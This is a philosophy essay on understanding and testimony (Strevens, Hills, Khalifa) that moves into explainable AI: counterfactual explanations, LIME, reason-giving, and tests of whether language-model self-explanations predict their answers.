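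Strevens proposes that to grasp a property is to be able to recognize instances of it. The more accurately a person can do this, and the more varied the instances they can recognize, the better their grasp. The rote student can identify the effective population in textbook cases but not in the countless others that an expert could handle, so his grasp is weak. Similarly, physics students soon learn to draw the force that a frictionless slope exerts on a block sliding down it, at a right angle to the slope's surface, but they leave the force out or put it in the wrong place when the setup changes. Once the idea "clicks", they can draw it in almost any setup, and Strevens takes this new ability to be the same thing as their new grasp.

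The recognition must be unaided. After the Second World War, physics laboratories hired people to look for the tracks of protons and other particles in thousands of photographs. Some became very good at it without knowing what a proton was. Strevens does not think their skill gave them much grasp of protons, because they depended on physicists to produce the photographs.

Another case led Strevens to amend the theory. Let a "thrime" be a prime number between 15 and 30. Someone who has never heard this definition could learn that the thrimes are 17, 19, 23 and 29, and would then recognize every one without knowing what makes it a thrime. Strevens answers that this person thinks about the property only through the word "thrime", and that the list plays no part in that thinking. He now says that a person grasps a property to the extent that whatever enables them to think about it also enables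 them to recognize it.

The theory so far covers properties, such as being a proton, better than it covers dependence relations. Strevens expects to extend it so that grasping a causal structure would mean recognizing that structure where it occurs. That would bring his view close to Grimm's, because someone who recognizes that the spill depended on the knee and not on the music already knows what would have happened if the knee had stayed still or the music had stopped.

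### Whether right answers are enough

The rote student is a problem for the view that understanding why is just the ability to answer what-if questions, because he can answer some of them and still lacks something. The natural reply is that he can't answer enough of them, since he starts to get them wrong once they go beyond the cases he has memorized. So we don't have to suppose that he lacks something else that would make no difference to his answers.

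For this reply to work, we need some idea of which questions count. Nobody can answer every question, and the biology student shouldn't lose credit because he can't say what would happen to his animals on Mars. Hitchcock and Woodward's point about explanations that hold only for scattered cases helps here. A herd in which one male fathers all the young differs only slightly from the textbook herd, so a wrong answer about it is more serious than a wrong answer about a remote case.

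A harder objection is that a student with a good enough memory might learn all the answers. The person with the list of thrimes has done so for one kind of question. But she couldn't say whether 31 would have been a thrime had the definition run up to 35, because her list doesn't cover that. For effective populations, as Strevens says, there are infinitely many combinations of ecosystems and questions, so no list could be long enough. Anyone who reliably got unfamiliar cases right without help would have to rely on something more general than memorized answers.

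On one view, defended by Queloz and Beckmann (2026) in *Why We Care About Understanding*, this more general thing is the understanding, and right answers are only evidence of it. They distinguish competence, which is a matter of what people succeed in doing, from understanding, which is a matter of how their minds are organized. To understand a subject, on their account, is to have a mental model of how its parts are related. People who have such a model tend to cope when conditions change, so when someone succeeds only in routine conditions, we count it as evidence that they do not understand. Bourget (2017), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, contrasts theories that explain grasping by the inferences a person can make with theories that explain it by conscious experience. If conscious experience explains grasping, right answers would again be at most a sign of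 it.

These philosophers disagree about what understanding is, but the disagreement matters less when we want to find out whether a particular person has it. We can ask the student about the herd with one father, even though we can't inspect his mental model or share his experience.

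## Understanding as ability, and whether testimony can pass it on

The biology student who had learned his formulas by rote struggled with a herd they did not obviously cover. The philosopher Alison Hills thinks the ability to deal with new cases is part of understanding, not only a sign of it. In *Understanding Why* (2016), she argues that a person who understands why p has control of the relation between p and its reason q, and can use it to explain things and draw conclusions. If she is right, it is unclear how anyone could come to understand something by listening to an expert, since people do not usually gain abilities by believing what they hear.

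### Six abilities

Hills first developed her account for moral questions. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she imagines Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat but comes to realize that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking them through, Eleanor asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Suppose the friend adds that it is wrong because animals suffer, and suppose both claims are true. Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong and knows the reason. But she has no idea what to say when someone asks her about fish, or about animals that farmers rear well.

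Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, lists six things that a person who understands why p can do, at least to some extent and in the right circumstances:

1. Follow someone else's explanation of why p. Eleanor can follow her friend's one sentence, though she might get lost if the friend went on to say why an animal's pain matters at all.
2. Explain why p in their own words. Eleanor can repeat the sentence. Someone who understood could also put the point differently, perhaps by describing the life of a hen in a crowded shed.
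3. Conclude that p, or that p is probably true, from the information that q. If Eleanor had seen a film about factory farms before she spoke to her friend, she should have been able to work out for herself that eating meat is wrong.
4. Draw the right conclusion in a similar case, where both the reason and the conclusion are slightly different. If Eleanor learns that fish suffer when trawlers catch them, she should conclude that eating those fish is probably wrong too. If she learns that a farmer's animals live well and die without pain, she should see that her friend's reason hardly applies to them. Eating them is then either acceptable or wrong for some other reason.
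5. Give the right explanation, q, when they know only that p. Someone who understands why eating meat is wrong will point to the suffering and not to the price of beef.
6. Give the right explanation in a similar case. If the friend says that testing cosmetics on rabbits is wrong as well, Eleanor should be able to suggest why.

These abilities come in degrees. Eleanor might be able to answer the question about fish but not one about oysters, which may not feel anything. For Hills, grasping the reason consists in having these abilities, whereas Grimm describes grasping as seeing how one thing depends on another and expects the abilities to follow from that.

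Hills requires only that people be able to explain things in their own words in the right circumstances, so her account can still credit understanding to a man who has lost his speech after a stroke. This responds to the worry that her requirement, like Höhl's similar one, is too strict. She also allows that much of the reasoning may be implicit, and says in the 2016 article that a person can draw a conclusion from a reason without being aware of doing so.

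The same article gives a simpler example of knowledge without the abilities. Someone may have read in a book that Tibbles is a cat, that Tibbles is a mammal, and that she is a mammal because she is a cat. This person knows all three things but may still be unable to make the connection without the book. If so, they would not conclude on meeting another cat that it is a mammal.

Like Kvanvig with his room of falsified history books, Hills believes that people can understand without knowing. In her example, a woman reads in an otherwise unreliable textbook that Pol Pot was responsible for the deaths of millions. She understands why he was evil, although she does not know that he was. Hills explains the difference using Plato's idea that knowledge is true judgment that has been tied down. She thinks a reliable source can tie down knowledge, but a person's own abilities have to tie down understanding.

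### Why hearing an explanation may not be enough

One argument that testimony does not pass on understanding goes as follows. A listener who believes a reliable speaker comes to know that p because q. But to understand why p, the listener needs abilities such as the six above, and nobody gains these merely by believing what a speaker says. So nobody comes to understand why p merely by believing a speaker who says that p because q.

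Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, supports the step about abilities by comparing understanding to practical know-how. It is quite difficult to learn to swim or ride a bicycle by being told how, and she thinks understanding likewise takes practice. She claims only that testimony *usually* fails to pass understanding on.

She needs the qualification because a single sentence can pass on some abilities. A guest who is told the front door code can open the door. But the code is all the guest needs, and it works for only one door. "Because animals suffer" does not contain the answers about fish, oysters and well-kept hens. The argument is therefore much stronger for open-ended abilities like the one the biology student lacked.

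The more obvious problem is that teachers regularly bring about understanding by talking. Suppose the fire chief tells both the boy and his mother that faulty wiring caused the fire, and the mother has seen a frayed lamp cord throw sparks. She can say at once that the house would have survived with the electricity off, and that the same fault inside a metal pipe might have done no harm. She heard the same words as her son, so the difference in their understanding must come from what she already knew.

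Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony*, distinguishes two methods of teaching. In *transmission*, the listener accepts something on the speaker's word and gains second-hand knowledge, while in *propagation* the listener gains first-hand knowledge. A mathematics teacher who works through a short proof on the board aims for propagation. If the class later discovers that the teacher's degree is fake, students who only copied the proof down have reason to doubt the theorem, but those who followed it don't.

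Most explanations involve some of each. The mother depends on the chief for the fact that the wiring was faulty, and she would have to withdraw that part if he turned out to be an impostor. But she doesn't depend on him for the connection between bad wiring and fire. Similarly, the woman with the unreliable textbook read about the deaths in the book but saw for herself what they implied about Pol Pot. So testimony can supply the facts in an explanation, but the listener has to see how those facts lead to the conclusion.

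In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Boyd argues that this division gives testimony too little credit. Boyd accepts that testimony may merely cause understanding, as a smack on the head might jolt someone into realizing something, but says it can also be a *source* of understanding, meaning that the listener's justification comes from what the speaker said. According to Boyd, philosophers have missed this because they treat testimony as pure deference, in which the listener contributes nothing. But even a listener who accepts a plain fact has to interpret the words, so testimony is never quite pure deference. Boyd calls testimony cooperative when the listener's background knowledge plays a significant part in the result.

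Boyd takes a case from the philosopher Paulina Sliwa. Sam is standing by a lake in an expensive new suit when he sees a child drowning. He believes it would be good to save the child but can't decide whether to ruin the suit, so he calls a reliable friend, who tells him to go in. Sam saves the child. He knew what to do this time, but Boyd points out that he might not know next time, if the person in the water were a short adult or the suit were an old one. If the friend had instead reminded him how little a suit matters compared with a life, which Sam presumably already believed, that might have been enough for him to see what to do in all of these cases.

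Boyd would call this understanding from testimony, and Hills could call it propagation. The choice of word matters for Boyd's main concern, which is whether there is anything improper about relying on moral testimony, but it matters less for how understanding comes about, because both think the listener has to contribute something.

Giving a reason along with the verdict often helps the listener to do this. Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, observe that accepting on someone's word that an act is wrong because it is unjust seems less amiss than accepting simply that it is wrong. But a reason does not always help enough. Hills's 2013 survey quotes Karen Jones's description of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but can reliably recognize only blatant cases. When the women around him explain a subtler case, he can sometimes see what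 they mean, but he is bad at applying the word "sexist" to the next subtle one. Jones concludes that he should have taken the women's word for it when he could not see their reasons.

Peter's position raises the question of whether taking someone's word makes it harder to understand later. Hills agrees that trust has a crucial role in moral education, since children have to start somewhere. But she suspects that people who want to judge for themselves must usually suspend the belief they took on trust, because it is difficult to work out an answer they already have. She coins the word "ulief" for a judgment that responds to reasons but not to someone's bare assertion. By contrast, *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, argues that a person who is ignorant of a moral truth has no understanding of it to lose, and that it is probably easier to reach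 understanding from knowledge than from ignorance. This seems right, at least outside morality. Students who look up an answer at the back of the book often find the method more easily because they know what result it has to give, though the main danger is that they will stop once they have the answer.

### Could the abilities come from knowledge?

Defenders of the traditional view can accept that people who understand have these abilities. They can say that the abilities come from knowledge, and that people who understand more simply know more.

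In *EMU Defended*, Khalifa holds that the abilities involved in understanding why p are nothing more than the reliable mental abilities involved in knowing a correct explanation of p. He is replying to Mark Newman, who compares two people. One has memorized the statement that an airplane can fly because of the difference in air pressure between the top and bottom of its wing, but she can't say how a hang-glider or a helicopter stays up. The other can pick out which properties of the wing are responsible, and so can see how the hang-glider and the helicopter fly as well. Newman thinks the second person has a kind of know-how that no amount of factual knowledge could provide.

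Khalifa answers that the second person knows more facts. She knows that a difference in air pressure also holds up the hang-glider, and she knows in more detail how the pressure is linked to the flight. On his view this is a difference of degree, because "the more that one can explain, the more one understands". The same could be said of Eleanor. She knows one statement about meat, while someone who understands the matter better also knows what is wrong with trawling and with testing cosmetics on rabbits, and what makes the well-kept hens different. Hu defends the traditional view in a similar spirit, arguing that knowing a cause already brings at least a rudimentary understanding.

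Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that Hills's conception of moral understanding is too narrow, and defines moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong. An attractive consequence is that kind and sensible people who nearly always see what they ought to do, but are very bad at explaining it, can still understand morality very well. Hills's list counts their inability to explain against them.

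The comparison with swimming is also weaker than it seems, because swimming is a physical skill and Eleanor only has to make a judgment about fish. Many judgments take years of practice and still result in ordinary knowledge. A doctor, for example, needs long training to learn from an X-ray that a bone is broken. So understanding could still be a kind of knowledge even if it requires abilities that people develop by practice.

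Knowing something does not by itself bring the ability to handle similar cases. People who know something would not easily have been wrong about it if the facts had been slightly different, but they may still be unable to say what would have happened if they had been. If a candle had started the fire, the chief would have said so and the boy would have believed him. Relying on the chief therefore makes the boy's belief quite reliable, but it doesn't follow that the boy can say anything about what a candle would have done. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, objects more generally that reductionist arguments about abilities rest on a confusion, because some abilities are only prerequisites for gaining knowledge. For example, the boy needed to know English and to recognize a fire chief, but neither ability lets him say what would have happened with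 the power off.

Khalifa's position is stronger than that, but it depends on how much it takes to know an explanation. If reading it in a reliable book is enough, the person who memorized the sentence about airplanes could memorize others about hang-gliders and helicopters. She would then know three explanations but might still be unable to explain how a kite flies. Khalifa would have to say that she now understands flight a good deal better, which is hard to accept.

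Suppose instead that knowing an explanation requires being able to tell it apart from incorrect ones without relying on the book. Khalifa does say that explanatory abilities are reliable only if they let people discriminate in this way. By that standard, the memorizer probably doesn't know why airplanes fly, and the traditional view is right about her. But an expert can't pass on this kind of knowledge in a sentence either. It is therefore hard to see how the traditional view could set one standard that requires these abilities and still lets knowledge pass easily from speaker to listener.

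Hills points out that even philosophers who consider know-how, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle, a kind of propositional knowledge admit that it is difficult to pass on by testimony. She therefore thinks the most significant question is whether understanding differs from ordinary knowledge in ways that affect what people can get by trusting others. Understanding does differ in this way, whether or not it counts as a kind of knowledge.

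### Acting rightly on someone else's word

Hills became interested in understanding because of a puzzle about advice. If an economist says that raising the sales tax by 1% will bring in a certain sum, it is reasonable to check her credentials and believe her. If she adds that raising it would be morally wrong, most people would want to know why rather than simply take her word for it. This is partly because moral advisers disagree and may be biased. But Hills notes that people also think they ought to make up their own minds, and this cannot be because they consider themselves more reliable than everyone else.

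Her explanation is that something is missing when people act rightly on advice they don't understand. She imagines someone whose seriously ill friend has asked for help in ending her life. Unsure what to do, the person asks a parish priest, who answers without giving reasons. If the answer is correct and the person follows it, both of them know what is right, but only the priest has responded to the considerations that make it right.

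This affects the moral worth of an action. An action has moral worth if it is right and the person does it for the right reasons. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one out of duty and the other because honesty is good for business. Hills adds a third, who gives correct change only because someone said it was right. This shopkeeper may be well-meaning, but the reasons that make honesty right played no direct part in the decision. In Hills's view, the action is right but lacks full moral worth.

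Julia Markovits disagrees, as Hills reports in the 2013 survey. If a doctor has good evidence that a medicine will work and tells a patient to take it, the patient has a good reason to take it, and seems to do the right thing for the right reason. Markovits argues that moral advice can work the same way. Hills replies that the doctor has expertise the patient lacks, and that we should likewise be able to say that the moral adviser has something the other person lacks. She doubts Markovits can account for this. The reply shows that the adviser is in a better position, but not that the other person deserves no credit. Someone who looks hard for good advice because she badly wants to do the right thing surely deserves some credit. Since Hills grants that such a person is well motivated and claims only that the action falls short of *full* moral worth, the two views may not be very far apart.

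Hills also does not think that everyone should always rely on their own judgment. A temperate person stops after one glass of wine, but someone who knows he won't stop at one may do better not to start. Similarly, a person with poor moral judgment may do better to follow advice.

Samuel Dishaw's *The Object of Moral Understanding* (2024) raises a different doubt about tying moral action so closely to understanding why. It describes a hedge fund manager who wants to buy the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need and then raise the price. He can explain very well why this would be wrong, since he could never justify it to the people who could no longer afford the medicine. But he does not see this as a reason to drop the plan. Dishaw says that the manager lacks moral understanding because he fails to see how the wrongness of the plan bears on what he should do. This is more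 than weakness of will, since a weak-willed manager would at least conclude that he ought not to raise the price.

People can also understand a good deal while getting the verdict wrong. Dishaw's example is Anna, a journalist about to leave for a dangerous region, who weighs her family's worry against the wrong of lying to them and decides to lie. If this is a mistake, she can't understand why lying is right, because it isn't, but she has taken the right considerations seriously. Hills's six abilities therefore seem to leave out part of what people need when they decide how to act. They fit better where the question is only why something is so.

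Someone who relies on moral testimony also loses the ability to justify an action to other people. Hills opens her 2015 chapter with a remark by the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who says that when someone calls his plans immoral, he reacts not by "asking for his credentials but for his reasons". Suppose Eleanor refuses the main course at a dinner party and her host asks why. She says that animals suffer. The host replies that the fish came from a local stream, or that the chicken spent its life roaming the garden. Eleanor cannot tell whether this makes any difference, so she can only refer the host to her friend.

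In *Moral Testimony and Moral Responsibility*, Hills asks whether people who trust moral advice can pass blame and requests for justification back to the adviser in this way. She considers three ways in which responsibility might shift, and arrives at an account of shared agency, the idea that people can act together. Whichever account is right, referring questions back to the adviser is bad for the people a decision affects. Suppose a school principal expels a student on a consultant's advice, and the parents object that their son was not at school on the day in question. If the principal doesn't understand the consultant's reasons, she cannot judge whether the objection matters, so she can neither defend the decision nor see that she should reverse it.

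The example also shows why knowing one reason is rarely enough to justify a decision. People who object tend to point out some way the case differs from what the reason suggests. In effect they ask what-if questions, and someone who knows only the reason as the adviser worded it will soon run out of answers.

Relying on testimony is less of a problem outside morality. Nobody thinks worse of a family for trusting the fire chief about the cause of a fire, and Hills's points about virtue and moral worth do not apply to them. But if they rebuild the house and an electrician proposes a cheaper kind of cable, they will need to know whether it could cause the same problem, and they cannot work that out just from being told that the cause was faulty wiring.

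### What an expert's explanation has to achieve

An expert's explanation gives a listener understanding only if the listener can work out cases it did not cover. Philosophers on both sides of the debate can accept this test.

The cases should be close to the original, for the reason Hitchcock and Woodward gave in discussing depth. Eleanor's friend should ask her about fish before asking about intelligent aliens. The listener also has to answer without help. If an expert stays on the phone, or an AI system supplies answers on demand, Eleanor can answer every question at the dinner party, but she would be passing on testimony each time. A yes-or-no question is a weak test by itself, since she could get it right half the time by guessing. Asking her *why* the well-kept hens are different is more informative.

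When a listener fails to understand, it may not be clear why. The chief's two words were enough for the mother but not for her son, so an explanation that fails with one listener may still work for others. Peter got good explanations from knowledgeable people and still could not handle the next case. An expert therefore has to find out what a particular listener already knows, and the easiest way is to hold something back and ask about it. The fire chief could ask the boy whether the house would have burned down with the electricity off. If the chief has already told him the answer, he will need a different question.

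## Explaining the conclusion and explaining the system that reached it

The family whose house burned down could ask the fire chief why it burned, or why he thinks the wiring was to blame. He might answer the second question by pointing to scorch marks around a socket. The marks led him to his conclusion, but they did not start the fire.

Someone who wants an AI system's conclusion explained may be asking either of two questions. "Why is this so?" is about what a fact in the world depends on, while "Why did the system say so?" is about what the system's output depends on. Explainable AI, which tries to make opaque systems understandable, mostly deals with the second question. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who contrasts making sense of a model with "an explanation of how the world works".

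### Two questions about one scan

Suppose a hospital uses a model to check chest X-rays for pneumonia. The model labels one patient's scan "pneumonia", and she does have it.

The patient has pneumonia because a stroke left her unable to swallow properly, so some food went into her right lung and bacteria multiplied there. If she had been able to swallow normally, she would probably not have fallen ill. This may be all her doctors want to know, but it doesn't explain why the model gave the right answer. The output may have depended on a cloudy patch over the lung, or on a small metal marker in the corner of the image, which technicians use on scans from portable machines. Hospitals use these machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, so a model could get many cases right by responding to the marker. An engineer can test this by erasing the marker from the image and running the model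 again. If the label changes to "healthy", the output depended on the marker, even though the marker has no effect on whether the patient is ill.

A full answer to the question about the model can also leave the question about the patient unanswered. Suppose the engineer works out exactly how the output varies with every part of the image and finds that the cloudy patch was decisive. The patch is a result of the infection, just as a low barometer reading is a result of low air pressure. Nobody could learn from the patch that the patient had trouble swallowing. Dependence can also run in opposite directions in the model and in the world. If a program calculates a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, the program's output depends on the shadow's length, even though the shadow's length depends on the pole's height.

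Still, knowing what a model responds to can help people understand the world if they have evidence that connects the two. The philosopher Emily Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty, and argues that it, rather than a model's complexity, limits how much we can understand with the model's help. A one-line rule that outputs "pneumonia" whenever the marker is present would be easy to follow but teach us nothing about lungs. A complicated model that responds to cloudy patches could teach us more, because doctors already have good evidence that infected lungs look cloudy on a scan. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, gives an example where the link is missing. A system that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on an accuracy test, but expert knowledge suggests that face shape is not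 a reliable sign of criminality.

Complexity still matters, because we can only look for evidence of a link once we have some idea of what the model responds to. Fleisher (2022) adds in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that even if we knew which features of the world a model tracks, they might be too complex or too oddly put together for us to make sense of.

### The nearest change that would have altered the decision

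One popular way to explain an automated decision is to answer a single what-if question: "With 5,000 more in income, the loan would have been granted." Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation, because it describes a case that did not occur. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who introduced the method, wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

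A program finds the explanation by searching through altered versions of the application. Let x be the actual application, x′ an altered one, f(x′) the model's output for the altered one, and y′ the output the applicant wants. The program looks for the x′ that makes

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible. The first term is large if the altered application misses the desired result, and λ sets how much this counts. The second term, d, measures how far the altered application is from the real one. For each feature, the program divides the size of the change by the amount that people typically differ on that feature, and then adds up the results. Without this step, 5,000 more in income would count as a far bigger change than being 20 years older.

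Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by adding their income in thousands to half their savings in thousands, then subtracting five points if they live in a certain district. The lender approves loans at 50 points. Sara lives in the district, earns 42,000 and has savings of 16,000, so she gets 42 + 8 − 5 = 45 points. She would reach 50 with 5,000 more in income, 10,000 more in savings, or an address in another district. If people typically differ by 10,000 in income and 8,000 in savings, the change in income has a distance of 0.5 and the change in savings a distance of 1.25. The program therefore reports only the change in income, as long as it assigns a change of address a distance greater than 0.5.

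Sara's income is a cause of the refusal by Woodward's definition, because changing it while holding everything else fixed would change the output. Some counterfactual explanations change several features at once, for instance by adding 3,000 to her income and 4,000 to her savings. We can then treat the two features as one factor, which passes the same test. So a true counterfactual explanation always gives some causal information.

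But Sara can't rely on the explanation to give her all the causes. Her savings and her address also pass the test, and it mentions neither. A dishonest lender could keep her address out of the explanation by counting any change of address as a very large one. Even honest lenders may leave out changes that people cannot make, such as a change of race or age. Applicants may therefore never hear about the causes they have most reason to contest.

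The lender could add a second list of every cause of the refusal, including features that matter only in combination. Three features form seven groups to check, but twenty form more than a million, and each group can take many different values. It is unclear whether this would be practical for a large model.

Even a complete list would cover only what the model's output depends on. Suppose the model also counts how long applicants have worked for their current employer. Sara might take a better-paid job to earn the extra 5,000, only for the lender to refuse her again because she has just changed jobs. Páez points out in *Axe the X in XAI* that many of these methods assume each feature can change without affecting the others. The numbers on an application form can be changed one at a time, but changing one of the circumstances they describe often changes others.

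### Ranking explanations of a system

Sara will probably assume that 6,000 more in income would also have been enough. This is a reasonable guess, but the lender didn't tell her that. She is assuming that more income always helps, and some models don't follow such simple rules.

In earlier work that Páez quotes, Buijsman concludes that "a counterfactual is only helpful when it suggests a reasonable generalization". Suppose a ball breaks a window. The window would have survived if the Earth had been far more massive, but knowing this doesn't help someone who doesn't realize that stronger gravity would have pulled the ball to the ground before it reached the window. Buijsman therefore uses Woodward's theory of explanation to judge explanations of AI systems. Such an explanation needs a generalization that covers both the actual case and at least one case with a different outcome, and it is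 better the more what-if questions it answers.

This favors accurate explanations, and also ones that describe the input in suitably general terms. In one experiment, an image classifier labeled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana. It got the same photograph right when the shovel was red or blue. We could explain the mistake by listing the yellow pixels, or by saying that the picture was mostly yellow. If the classifier makes the same mistake with other yellow pictures, the second explanation is better, because it also covers pictures in which different pixels are yellow.

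Buijsman also prefers explanations that apply to more than one system. Another classifier recognized the tench, a fish that anglers like to hold up for photographs, by the human fingers around it. We could say that this classifier responds to fingers, or that systems trained on examples tend to pick up any feature that regularly goes with the right answer, which would also explain mistakes by many other systems. Hitchcock and Woodward would not call the broader explanation deeper just because it covers more objects, but it also tells us more about the tench classifier, which would have learned something different from photographs of tench without hands.

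Some experimental evidence suggests that people need rules as well as cases. Páez describes a 2021 study by van der Waa and colleagues in which people tried to understand a system's advice. Those who saw only counterfactual cases did no better than those who got no explanation, either at identifying the deciding factor or at predicting the advice in new situations. Rules helped people identify the deciding factor but not predict new advice. This is rather weak support for rules, since predicting new cases is the better sign of understanding. The experimenters suspected that their rules were too narrow, because each applied to only one piece of advice.

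### Rationalizations or idealized models?

Another common approach is to build a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Fleisher's main example is LIME. To explain why a classifier labeled a photograph "wolf", LIME makes many copies of it with different parts grayed out, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits the results with a simple formula in which each part of the image raises or lowers the "wolf" score by a fixed amount, giving the most weight to the copies most like the original. LIME then shows the user the parts with the largest effect in the formula. In one case, it revealed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

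Critics object that such explanations are rationalizations, made up after the fact. The classifier doesn't use LIME's formula, and the two sometimes give different results. Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, call these explanations "fool's gold" and say they produce only "ersatz understanding". Rudin goes further and says that "explanations must be wrong", because if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, we could use it in place of the model.

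Fleisher agrees that LIME's formula works differently from the classifier and does not match it perfectly. He denies that this prevents it from giving people a significant degree of understanding, because scientists learn a great deal from models with the same two faults. According to the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. The law treats molecules as tiny spheres that do not attract one another, although real molecules do. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 0 °C in a 22.4-liter container, this hardly matters. The law gives a pressure of one atmosphere, and the van der Waals equation, which allows for the attraction, gives about half a percent less. If we squeeze the gas into one liter, the law gives about 22 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation about 20.

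Catherine Elgin calls such useful inaccuracies "felicitous falsehoods". They make a model simple enough for people to use, but they can also be informative in themselves. The ideal gas law leaves out the attraction between molecules, which shows that this attraction barely affects the pressure of a thin gas. Scientists also leave out things that do make a difference, to see the effect of something else. Vampire bats feed neighbors that have failed to find blood, and biologists explain this with a model in which two bats repeatedly choose whether to share. The model assumes that the population is infinite and reproduces asexually, neither of which is remotely true, but it shows how sharing can pay off in the long run when others return the favor.

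Fleisher thinks LIME's inaccuracies are useful in the same ways. People can follow a simple formula, and the grayed-out areas show what made little difference to the label. LIME also ignores features that would matter only if they changed drastically, because people usually want to know about smaller changes.

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez describes a moderate position on which an explanation can be partly false and still give understanding, as long as its central claims are true. By this standard, the ideal gas law can give understanding, but a homeowner who wrongly blames an arsonist does not understand why the house burned down. The statement "the pressure doubled because the volume halved" can be true even though the law misdescribes the molecules. Similarly, LIME's formula can misdescribe the classifier's calculations as long as it is true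 that the classifier chose "wolf" because of the snow. If Sara's lender blames her income when the refusal depended only on her address, the explanation's central claim is false, so it can't be defended by comparing it to a scientific model.

We can often check the central claim. An engineer who doubts that the snow mattered can paint it out of the image and run the classifier again, which is an intervention in Woodward's sense. But suppose the classifier labels an image "wolf" only when it detects both snow and trees. Removing either one changes the label, and there may be no correct answer to how much each contributed. Fleisher admits that LIME and another popular method, SHAP, sometimes disagree about which features mattered most, and that small, deliberate changes can mislead some methods.

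Schuster and Boge point out that we usually have no correct explanation to compare the results with. They propose that different methods should agree in comparable cases, and that each method should give consistent explanations for similar cases. They consider the second requirement necessary because several methods could agree and all be wrong. Fleisher has shown that explanations like LIME's can have value in principle, but each one still needs its own evidence.

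### Understanding a system by being able to use it

Páez would rather ask whether people understand a system than argue about what counts as an explanation. In his view, they understand it to the extent that they can successfully use what they know about it, for example to predict what it will do with a new case or to repair it when it goes wrong. We can test this kind of understanding without looking inside anyone's mind. It also fits his view that a simpler model need only be "true enough", a phrase he takes from Elgin.

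His examples of helpful simple models include lists of if-then rules that estimate a patient's risk of stroke. The lists are no more complicated than the scoring systems doctors already use, and they were about as accurate as some more opaque methods. A doctor can follow a list to see why a patient is at high risk and which changes would have led to a different estimate. The lists also illustrate Rudin's advice to avoid opaque models where a simple one works about as well.

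Páez doubts that explanations of single outputs can do as much. He complains that a counterfactual explanation shows people how to change an output but not why it changes. He makes a similar complaint about methods that highlight the important parts of an image. He cites a study in which such highlighting did very little to help people predict what a classifier would do with new images.

But people can use a system successfully without understanding it. A loan broker may discover by trial and error that applications do better when they list a certain job title. She can profit from this without knowing why it works, but she won't know what to do when the lender updates its model. She is much like the biology student who memorized his formulas. Páez could reply that she can use the system in only one way and so understands it only slightly. That seems right, but it means we should judge understanding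 by the variety of things people can do, especially in unfamiliar cases, and not only by how well they do one task.

Doctors who know exactly when to trust the pneumonia model can use it very well but may still have no idea why a particular patient fell ill.

### Whether a system has reasons

When a loan officer refuses an application because the applicant's income is too low, we usually take the low income to be her reason. She believes people with low incomes are more likely to default, and she wants to avoid defaults. Some philosophers think we should explain AI decisions in the same way. Zerilli observes that people normally explain even important official decisions in the everyday language of reasons. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* argues that a person who oversees an AI system needs such explanations to take proper responsibility for its decisions.

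Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies that explainable AI methods cannot supply a system's reasons on either of the two main views of reasons. On the first view, a person's reasons are mental states or dispositions that lead them to act. The person must also take something to count in favor of the action, and Graff finds it unclear how anything inside an opaque model could amount to this. On the second view, giving someone's reasons means showing why the decision seemed good from their perspective. The loan officer could say why a low income counts against an applicant. To explain a model's decision this way, we would have to assume that the model has recognizable beliefs and concerns, and Graff argues that opaque models do not meet this condition.

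Defenders of reason-giving explanations sometimes point out that human decisions are opaque too, and that we are usually satisfied when people give us simplified reasons for them. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* denies that human and AI decisions are equally opaque.

Graff's argument is compatible with causal explanations. It can still be true that Sara would have got the loan with 5,000 more in income, or that the classifier output "wolf" because of the snow. Graff worries that people who mistake such facts for a system's reasons will expect too much of it and may rely on it too heavily. For instance, they may assume that the lender's model has a view about why income matters and would therefore make sensible exceptions.

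Buijsman accepts that current explanations of AI systems usually fall short of what we need, but argues that what matters is whether someone can explain the final decision. For example, the pneumonia model could flag a scan for a doctor, who could then examine the patient, order a blood test and justify her diagnosis without mentioning the model. This works because she can find and weigh the evidence herself, which people cannot readily do when a conclusion comes from superhuman reasoning.

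## Whether an AI's account of itself improves prediction or only confidence

The pneumonia model could only output a label, so an engineer had to find out what the label depended on. Anyone can ask a large language model why it gave an answer, and it will reply in fluent prose. This self-explanation is about the model's output rather than the world. We can test it by altering the question and checking whether the model's new answers fit the explanation.

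### Testing explanations by prediction

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test of counterfactual simulatability, which is how far an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answers to altered inputs. In the paper's example, a model is asked whether eagles can fly, answers yes, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would now expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it does, the explanation has led the reader to the right prediction, even though its claim about birds is false. If the model answers that penguins can't fly, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

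Researchers had already tested other kinds of explanation in this way, but Chen and colleagues were the first to do it with free-form explanations from language models. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. The explanation is sensible and would lead a reader to expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

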